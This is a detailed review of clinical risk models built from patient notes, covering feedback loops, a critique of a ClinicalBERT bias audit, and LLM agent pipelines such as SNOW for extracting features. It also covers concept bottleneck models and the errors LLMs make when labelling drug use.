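Suppose a model gives some patients a 40% risk of readmission, and home visits from a nurse reduce their readmission rate to 20%. A new model trained on these records would learn that such patients have a 20% risk. The hospital might then stop the visits, and the rate would return to 40%. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes this problem for EuroSCORE2, a heart risk score. If developers refitted it to current patients, the new score would estimate the risk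 after doctors had seen the old score and possibly acted on it. One solution is to withhold scores for some patients, which gives developers data that the score hasn't affected but denies those patients any benefit from the model.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that using a model can make some patients worse off without reducing its measured ability to rank patients. A model might learn that patients described as "noncompliant" do badly after an operation. If surgeons then stop offering them the operation and more of them die, the deaths seem to confirm the prediction. If staff use the word more readily about one group, each retraining could widen the gap between that group and others. Feedback could also occur through the notes themselves, if staff write the risk score into a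 note and copy it into later ones.

No published study seems to have measured such a loop for a note-based model in use. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* stated that no one had yet observed bias feedback loops in healthcare. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) used real Stanford records to study models that flag laboratory tests with predictable results, but it only simulated their deployment. NYUTron's live test could not have created a loop through treatment because staff did not act on the model's scores. Feedback could plausibly make note-based models amplify bias, but the size of the effect is unknown.

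### The 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT

Soetan's 2026 paper *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* makes the most direct claim that a clinical language model amplifies bias. Soetan inserted eight combinations of race and gender into 98 sentences from MIMIC-III notes. For example, "The patient requested not to unwrap" became "The black male patient requested not to unwrap". Soetan then hid a word such as "requested" and compared the probability that Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT gave that word for each group with the probability it gave for a white man.

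Soetan compared the model's probabilities with how often each word appears in notes about patients of each race, and reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) had the opposite sign to the difference in the notes. For example, "requested" was more common in Black patients' notes than in white patients', but the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from amplification inside the model rather than from the training data.

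An opposite sign, though, is a reversal. Amplification in the usual sense would require the same sign and a larger difference, which Soetan's scheme would classify as merely reflecting the data. If the reversals are real, they suggest that the model isn't simply copying word frequencies. Something similar may have happened in the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose model favoured male words for mental illness although most of the patients concerned were women.

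The number 32 is also doubtful, because the tables of significant results list only 17. Two other tables compare the model with the notes, one with 12 rows and the other with eight. Counting the 12 rows twice and the eight once gives 32 findings and 21 contradictions, and matches the published totals for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. Those 12 rows cover four words, three of which are not among the significant results.

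Of the 17 significant findings, 16 can be matched to the published word frequencies, and 13 of those are reversals. (The other finding concerns white women, for whom there is no separate frequency.) This share of reversals is even higher than Soetan reports, but many of them depend on tiny differences in the notes. The table shows the five words with reversals for Black patients, and its last column is an estimate. All the rates for Black patients are close to multiples of 0.77, which suggests that Soetan counted words in only about 13,000 tokens of Black patients' notes.

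| Word | Model's probability for Black patients | Black patients' notes, per 10,000 tokens | White patients' notes, per 10,000 tokens | Implied count in Black patients' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| requested | Lower | 8.46 | 4.49 | 11 |
| agreed | Lower | 5.38 | 5.17 | 7 |
| agitated | Lower | 4.62 | 4.38 | 6 |
| declined | Lower | 8.46 | 5.96 | 11 |
| refused | Lower (women only) | 15.38 | 7.75 | 20 |

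At the rate for white patients, "agitated" would have appeared 5.7 times instead of six, and "agreed" 6.7 times instead of seven. Both contradictions would disappear if each word had appeared one time fewer. The counts for Hispanic and Asian patients are even smaller, ranging from zero to about ten. The main table gives a higher rate of "compliance" for Black patients than for white patients, while the appendix gives a lower one.

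Another weakness, which Soetan acknowledges, is that the baseline measures a word's overall frequency, while the model predicts a word in a particular sentence. A better baseline would be how often "requested" appears in similar sentences about Black men. The baseline also combines men and women, although the model's results are separate for each. In addition, the phrase "black male patient" may be rare in the notes, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it processes ordinary text.

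Soetan reports that all 17 findings remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing. This method sorts the p-values and compares the kth smallest with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. Two of the 17 have a p-value of 0.050, which can pass only if m is 17. The correction therefore seems to have included only results that were already significant.

Testing the 12 words in the frequency table for seven groups would make 84 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. After correction for 84 tests, only four of the 17 findings remain significant, namely the lower probabilities of "requested" and "agreed" for Black men and Black women. The reported statistics also imply that each word was tested in only about five to 20 of the 98 sentences.

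The audit is thus reasonable evidence that this model links "requested" and "agreed" less strongly with Black patients. The notes show no real difference for "agreed", so only "requested" gives fairly convincing evidence that the model reverses a difference in the notes. The audit does not demonstrate amplification.

### Other comparisons with training data

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) made a better-matched comparison, though with general language models. They counted how often 89 diseases appeared near terms for each demographic group in the Pile, a public collection of English text. They then measured the probability that models trained only on the Pile assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America".

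The models' associations between diseases and demographic groups matched those in the Pile, whatever the model's size, but often disagreed with real disease rates. This suggests that the models reproduced the bias in the text. However, the comparison covered the order of the groups and not the size of the differences, so a model that doubled every gap would have given the same result. The counts of race mentions also included phrases such as "white blood cells".

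Other studies compare a model's output with real patients instead of its training data. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* cites work in which GPT-4 invented patients with rheumatoid arthritis and made 97% of them women, compared with about 66% of real patients. The general-purpose model OLMo made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients women, compared with about 76% in reality. But the models may have learned from text that already overstated the share of women.

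The way a model chooses words can exaggerate a bias further, much as a cut-off does. In their editing experiments, the researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes likely words even more likely. If a model gave "female" a probability of 76% and "male" 24%, that setting alone would raise the share of women to about 84%. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compares GPT-4's output with text collections that developers often use, but notes that developers rarely disclose their actual training data.

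In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine models with three designs and three text collections, one of them biomedical. They compared the tone of the models' sentences about different groups with the tone of Wikipedia. Most models reduced the high share of negative text about Hispanic people. Some increased the already high share of neutral text about European Americans, and some increased the positive text about Asian Americans. The same model can therefore weaken one difference and amplify another. However, Wikipedia is again only a substitute for the training data, and the biomedical collection consisted mainly of scientific articles, not patients' notes.

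Recent studies of care decisions also lack a training-data baseline. In *Disparity Laundering* (2026), teams of language models tended to recommend more care when a case described a Black patient. This held for 22 of 25 comparisons, including testing, admission and pain relief. The models may have reversed the undertreatment found in some human decisions, but the study can't confirm this without a baseline. The models almost never mentioned race in their stated reasons, so reading those reasons would not have revealed the pattern.

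*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) trained a model on children's emergency records and found that a non-urgent triage score lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for white children. The paper concludes that models trained on biased data will apply those biases to future patients. That is plausible, but a difference in one feature's effect doesn't show whether the overall gap in predictions grew or shrank.

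Some papers use "amplify" without comparing the model's output with its sources. *Same child, different risk* states that language models sometimes amplify bias, and gives the example of a study in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race. Repeating a false claim is harmful, but it is reproduction unless the model makes the claim more often or more strongly than its sources did.

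The evidence that embeddings of clinical notes amplify bias is weak. None of these studies compares the gap in a note-based model's predictions with the gap in its training labels for real patients, and the simulation that came closest found a smaller gap in the output. Cut-offs can still amplify a difference, as simple arithmetic shows, and image classifiers have done so in controlled experiments.

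A hospital with its own training data could make the comparison with little effort. For each group, it would calculate the rate of the outcome in the training labels, the average score on new patients from the same population, and the share of those patients the model flags. If the gap between groups is wider in the average scores than in the labels, the model is widening it. If the gap widens only in the share of patients flagged, the hospital should reconsider the cut-off. To detect label bias, it would also need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on the label, such as the blood pressure and laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

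## Named features extracted by language models as an alternative

Shortcuts and biases would be easier to find in a risk model with named inputs. The Stanford group that introduced the term RFG has built SNOW (Scalable Note-to-Outcome Workflow), a system that produces such inputs. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) compares SNOW's features to embeddings and to features that clinicians extracted by hand.

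### How SNOW fills in a table

Unlike guided extraction, SNOW has a language model choose the variables as well. It divides the work among five agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Proposes features that could help predict the outcome, with instructions for finding them |
| Extraction | Applies the instructions to one note at a time |
| Validation | Compares a sample of the values with the notes, then accepts the feature, drops it or sends it back with new instructions |
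| Post-processing | Rescales, relabels or groups values when validation calls for it |
| Aggregation | Writes Python code to calculate features from other features, such as a maximum |

The group's project page, *SNOW*, follows one feature through this process. The feature is the percentage of the biopsy core from one small region at the left tip of the prostate that contains cancer. The discovery agent's instructions were to look for phrases that give a percentage of the core. This worked for "COMPRISING 50% OF THE CORE" but left a blank where the pathologist had recorded only a length, such as "1.0 CM".

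The validation agent flagged the blanks and added an instruction to divide the length of the tumour by the length of the core. The next attempt filled them in but mixed units. For a 2 mm tumour in a 0.8 cm core, it divided 2 by 0.8 and recorded 250% instead of 25%. The validation agent rejected this as impossible, asked for a check of the decimals and capped the values at 100%. The third attempt passed, with about 2% of values missing. It also distinguished a core with no abnormality, which counts as 0%, from a core with no prostate tissue, for which the value is unknown.

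The 250% was easy to catch because no percentage of a core can exceed 100. The same mistake with a 2 mm tumour in a 2.5 cm core would give 80% instead of 8%, and no range check would detect it. The cap could also turn an uncorrected 250% into a believable 100%. The validation agent reads only a sample of the notes, so a hospital would still need people to check some of the values.

SNOW aggregates values last. To calculate the share of biopsy regions with cancer, it first records a 1 or a 0 for each region, and its code then divides the number of positive regions by the number sampled. If five of 12 regions contain cancer, the result is 42%. SNOW calls this feature "percentage positive cores", although its instructions are to count regions. If the urologist took three cores from one of the five affected regions, all with cancer, and one core from every other region, seven of 14 cores would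 be positive, or 50%. A doctor who relied on the name would misread the number, but could find the mistake by reading the definition.

### The prostate cancer comparison

The study included 147 men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer at Stanford between 2005 and 2015. Eleven of them (7.5%) had a recurrence, defined as a specified rise in prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, within five years of treatment. The baseline model used structured data such as age, the highest PSA before treatment and a comorbidity index. Wang and colleagues then added features from the notes in several ways and fitted a logistic regression each time.

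| Features | Average AUC | Spread over 50 random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.691 | 0.079 |
| With clinician-guided extraction | 0.732 | 0.051 |
| With SNOW | 0.761 | 0.046 |
| With manual features | 0.771 | 0.036 |
| With any of 14 RFG configurations | No improvement | – |

Oncologists and data scientists spent about a year on the manual features. For guided extraction, a language model searched for the same features using detailed instructions based on what the team had learned. Two of the eight neural RFG configurations used a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that the group had fine-tuned on 16,872 pathology reports from other patients.

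No RFG configuration did better than structured data alone. Wang and colleagues therefore left out the individual scores, so readers can't see whether the embeddings made predictions slightly or much worse. They suggest that embeddings added too many columns for such a small sample. That probably explains part of the result, but they had compressed the embeddings, and SNOW's own table has 81 columns (five features for each of 14 regions and 11 for the whole patient). The content of the columns must matter too. Nearly all of SNOW's describe the grade or extent of the cancer, while an embedding also reflects the report's layout and wording.

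### What 11 recurrences can show

The AUC in this study is roughly the share of the 136 men without a recurrence who are ranked below a man with one, averaged over the 11 men with a recurrence. Each of the 11 therefore contributes up to about 0.09 to the AUC. SNOW's lead of 0.070 over structured data could come from one man with a recurrence moving up past 77% of the men without one. The difference of 0.010 between SNOW and the manual features is equivalent to one such man moving past 15 men without a recurrence.

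An AUC of 0.76 with 11 events and 136 non-events has a standard error of nearly 0.09 by a standard formula. The spreads in the table are smaller because they measure how much the result changed when the group split the same 147 men differently, and all fifty splits used the same 11 recurrences. The abstract says that SNOW "significantly" outperformed the baseline and RFG, but the paper also says that formal tests of AUC differences are unreliable in small samples.

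The comparison still suggests that SNOW's features were not far worse than the manual ones for these patients, and that a frozen embedding is a poor first choice for a cohort of this size. It can't show that SNOW is as good as manual extraction or better than guided extraction. It also can't reveal much about bias, because only 37 of the men were not recorded as white. If their recurrence rate was the same as everyone else's, about three of them had a recurrence.

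The results in the first version are all AUCs, but the same data allowed a more informative test. The manual table should contain the percentage of cancer for 12 cores from each of 147 men, or 1,764 values. Comparing these with SNOW's values one by one would measure its accuracy far more precisely than 11 recurrences can. It might also explain why guided extraction scored lower than the manual features, since both used the same definitions and could differ only in their values.

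### The revised study

A December 2025 revision gives an AUC of 0.767 for SNOW and 0.762 for manual features in the same 147 men, so SNOW is now slightly ahead. The manual score changed by 0.009 between versions, about as much as the original difference between the two methods. Neither version gives a good reason to prefer either method on accuracy.

The clearer advantage is in working time. SNOW produced the table in 12 hours, with five hours of oversight by clinicians. The revision describes this as about 48 times less expert effort, which implies about 240 hours for the manual table. The comparison excludes the work of designing SNOW, which was based on the manual protocol. The clinicians' oversight also qualifies the first version's description of SNOW as needing no human intervention.

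The revision adds a test on 2,084 patients in MIMIC-IV with a form of heart failure in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood. SNOW's features had an AUC of 0.851 for death within 30 days and 0.763 for death within a year, both better than structured data and RFG. The abstract doesn't give the RFG scores, so it doesn't show how large SNOW's advantage over RFG was. This is much stronger evidence than the prostate comparison, because the cohort is 14 times larger and the group did not adjust SNOW for the new disease. But it is one result from one hospital, and fine-tuned encoders have done better than frozen ones in large cohorts.

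If the table has a column for comfort care, a developer can delete it to see how much the AUC depends on decisions doctors had already made.

### Information that extraction leaves out

Another heart failure study had much less success with extracted fields. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClinNoteAgents*, used 3,544 discharge notes from 2,065 patients in MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days. A language model with 14 billion weights extracted vital signs, diagnoses and social circumstances from each note. It also wrote two kinds of summary. The researchers then trained three text classifiers on each version of the notes, with these AUCs:

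| Input | Words removed | Word counts | Clinical BERT-type encoder | Fine-tuned Qwen3 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | – | 0.654 | 0.610 | 0.606 |
| Summary without numbers | 61% | 0.643 | 0.605 | 0.563 |
| Ordinary summary | 83% | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.559 |
| Extracted fields | 91% | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.560 |

With word counts, the extracted fields lost about half of the full note's advantage over chance. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI agents in heart medicine, reports that the system preserved the predictive signal after removing 60–90% of the text, which is fair for the summary without numbers but not for the extracted fields.

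Some of the loss came from information the model missed. It extracted an average of 5.9 diagnoses per patient, while the billing records had 15.1. A language model used to compare the two lists counted only a quarter of the billed diagnoses as recovered, though some of the others may never have been in the note. Weight matters in heart failure because a sudden gain can mean fluid is building up. It was available for 16% of patients and matched the structured record in 58% of those cases. Some of the mismatches may still be correct, since patients can lose several kilograms of fluid during a stay.

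Oxygen saturation was more reliable, with a value for 86% of patients and a match in 94% of those cases. But transport, which can explain a missed appointment, appeared in only 37 notes. A blank there usually means that nobody asked, so a developer who fills blanks with "no problem" records patients as having no transport problem when their situation is unknown.

The study isn't a fair test of SNOW's approach. The fields seem to have gone into the classifiers as text, and a model that counts words can't use the size of a blood pressure reading. The study also had no loop to correct the extraction. Its cohort is unusual because it seems to include only stays that were followed by another one, so the task was to predict how soon patients would return. The study does show that a table can omit information that even simple word counts would have used.

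### Concept bottleneck models

Some researchers use concept bottleneck models, in which one component converts the input into a few named features, called concepts, and a simple predictor uses only those concepts. If the predictor is logistic regression, the formula is the same as in the opening section, except that each x is the answer to a question such as "Does the note mention a history of drug use?"

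This lets doctors correct errors. Suppose the answer to that question is "yes", its weight is 0.7 and the patient's predicted risk is 30%. A doctor who knows the patient has never used drugs can change the answer to "no", which halves the odds and lowers the risk to about 18%. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies such corrections in a model that identifies acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. It adds concepts from notes to those from structured data so that the model depends less on spurious information.

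The main difficulty is choosing the concepts, because the model can't use anything they leave out. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, have a language model revise them repeatedly:

1. The software starts with a few questions and drops one.
2. It finds phrases that predict the outcome beyond what the remaining questions explain, using half of the training patients.
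3. The language model proposes new questions based on those phrases and answers them for each patient.
4. The software decides whether to replace the dropped question, based on how well the old and new questions predict outcomes in the other half.

The last step protects against bad suggestions, since a question that only sounds sensible will usually fail on patients whose data weren't used to propose it. The process produces a collection of models, and the software averages their predictions.

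Feng and colleagues used this method to improve a hospital's model for heart failure readmission, training on 1,000 patients and testing on 500. The hospital's model, based on laboratory and other structured values, had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four concepts from the notes raised it to 0.64, while concepts that a language model proposed without revision gave 0.59. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.64 runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement may be due to chance. They did not compare the method with embeddings on this task.

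On average, four clinicians rated the concepts 2.5 out of 3 for relevance and the features from every other method 2.1 or lower. They liked that some concepts suggested an action, such as checking whether the patient had a follow-up appointment. These ratings don't measure whether the language model answered the question for each concept correctly.

Concepts can also be less transparent than their names suggest. Many models score each concept with a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asked whether a bird in a picture has a grey breast would answer 0 if it doesn't, but a model might give 0.2 to a bird with a blue breast or a grey head. The predictor can use that 0.2 as a hint about the species, although the hint has nothing to do with the stated concept. Researchers call this leakage, but it is different from the leakage that occurs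 when notes reveal the outcome.

Representing each concept as a vector preserves more information but brings back some of the opacity of embeddings. *ShifaMind* (2026) tries to avoid this in a system that assigns diagnosis codes. The system first gathers the evidence for each concept, then multiplies that evidence by values from the encoder, so the encoder can affect the diagnosis only by strengthening or weakening a concept. The restriction is sensible, but a doctor would still find the result harder to check than a column of yes and no answers.

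### Facts that extraction invents

A history of drug use was the most common concept in Feng and colleagues' heart failure models, appearing in 76% of the models. Language models often make mistakes when identifying this history. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* tested whether they could use social history passages in MIMIC-III to tell if a patient used drugs currently, in the past or not at all. The table gives the share of patients with no documented drug use whom the model wrongly labelled as current or past users.

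| Model and prompt | Note records alcohol use | Note doesn't record alcohol use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights), no examples | 66% | 29% |
| Same, three examples | 48% | 12% |
| Same, up to eight examples | 46% | 11% |
| Same, warning not to assume | 41% | 5% |
| Same, step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), fine-tuned | 32% | 12% |
| Qwen (72 billion weights), three examples | 63% | 47% |

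Smoking had a similar effect on the large Llama model when it was given no examples. Among patients without documented drug use, the model labelled 61% as users when the note recorded smoking and 30% when it didn't. The percentages imply that the test included 367 of these patients. The model labelled 160 of them as users. In a risk table, each error would appear under the clear heading "drug use", and a doctor might well believe it.

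The researchers removed all mentions of alcohol to test whether those words caused the errors. The false positive rate in notes that had recorded alcohol use fell from 66% to 55%, so the words have an effect. But the rate also fell slightly in the other notes, and about four fifths of the gap between the two kinds of note remained. Something else in the notes of people who drink, perhaps mentions of smoking or homelessness, must also lead the model to predict drug use.

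Among patients whose notes recorded alcohol use, the large Llama model, given no examples, wrongly labelled 71% of men and 54% of women as drug users. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model lowered the rates to 37% and 22%, but the gap stayed at about 15 percentage points. These figures are based on only 104 men and 41 women, so each gap is of borderline statistical significance. Qwen made more errors for women (68%) than for men (61%), so a general rule about gender is doubtful. A hospital would have to measure the gap in the model it plans to use.

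Step-by-step reasoning performed best among the prompts, but the study measured only false positives. A model that answered "none" for everyone would score perfectly, and the table doesn't show how many real drug users the more cautious prompts missed. The concern is realistic because step-by-step reasoning turned many right answers into wrong ones in later work by some of the same researchers.

Extraction works much better when a report states a measurement. The review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* describes a test in which five language models extracted fields from MRI reports. Average accuracy was generally above 96%, and all five models found the prostate volume every time. But scores varied by about 5% with the physician's writing style, so errors in a named feature can depend on who wrote the note.

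Software can prevent some made-up answers by restricting what a language model can choose. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, a model that matches features to diagnosis codes must first write search terms, and can then choose only from the codes that the search finds in an official database. This rules out nonexistent codes, but the model can still choose a real code for a disease the patient doesn't have. To help readers catch such errors, the table should keep the sentence each value came from. A reader could then see, for example, that "drug use: yes" was based on a sentence about beer.

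### Accurate extraction from a biased note

A feature can also be biased even when a language model extracts it from the notes without error. Suppose two groups of 100 patients each include 20 people who often miss doses of their medicine, but staff record this for 18 of them in one group and 10 in the other. A flawless extractor will mark "misses doses" for 18% of the first group and 10% of the second. A model that uses this feature will then treat the groups as different, although the same number of patients in each often miss doses.

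A feature's name may even make the problem worse. A nurse's remark that a patient is "noncompliant" is clearly an opinion, especially next to a sentence about the drug's cost. Once the remark becomes a 1 in a column called "nonadherence", it looks like a measurement. Guided extraction gives clinicians a chance to avoid this by choosing columns that depend less on judgment, such as the number of days without a prescription. In SNOW, the discovery agent chooses the columns, so someone should read its list of features before any model uses them.

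Named features can also reveal a patient's race. Wang and colleagues included race, ethnicity and language among their structured features, and planned a separate analysis without them. Those columns are easy to delete, but proxies for race, such as sickle cell disease, would remain, as they do in redacted notes.

Because the features have names, a hospital can compare them with sources outside the notes. If it suspects bias in the "misses doses" column, it can check the column against pharmacy records separately for each group. In the example, the records would show that 20% of patients in each group missed doses, and the hospital could then correct the column or replace it with the pharmacy data.
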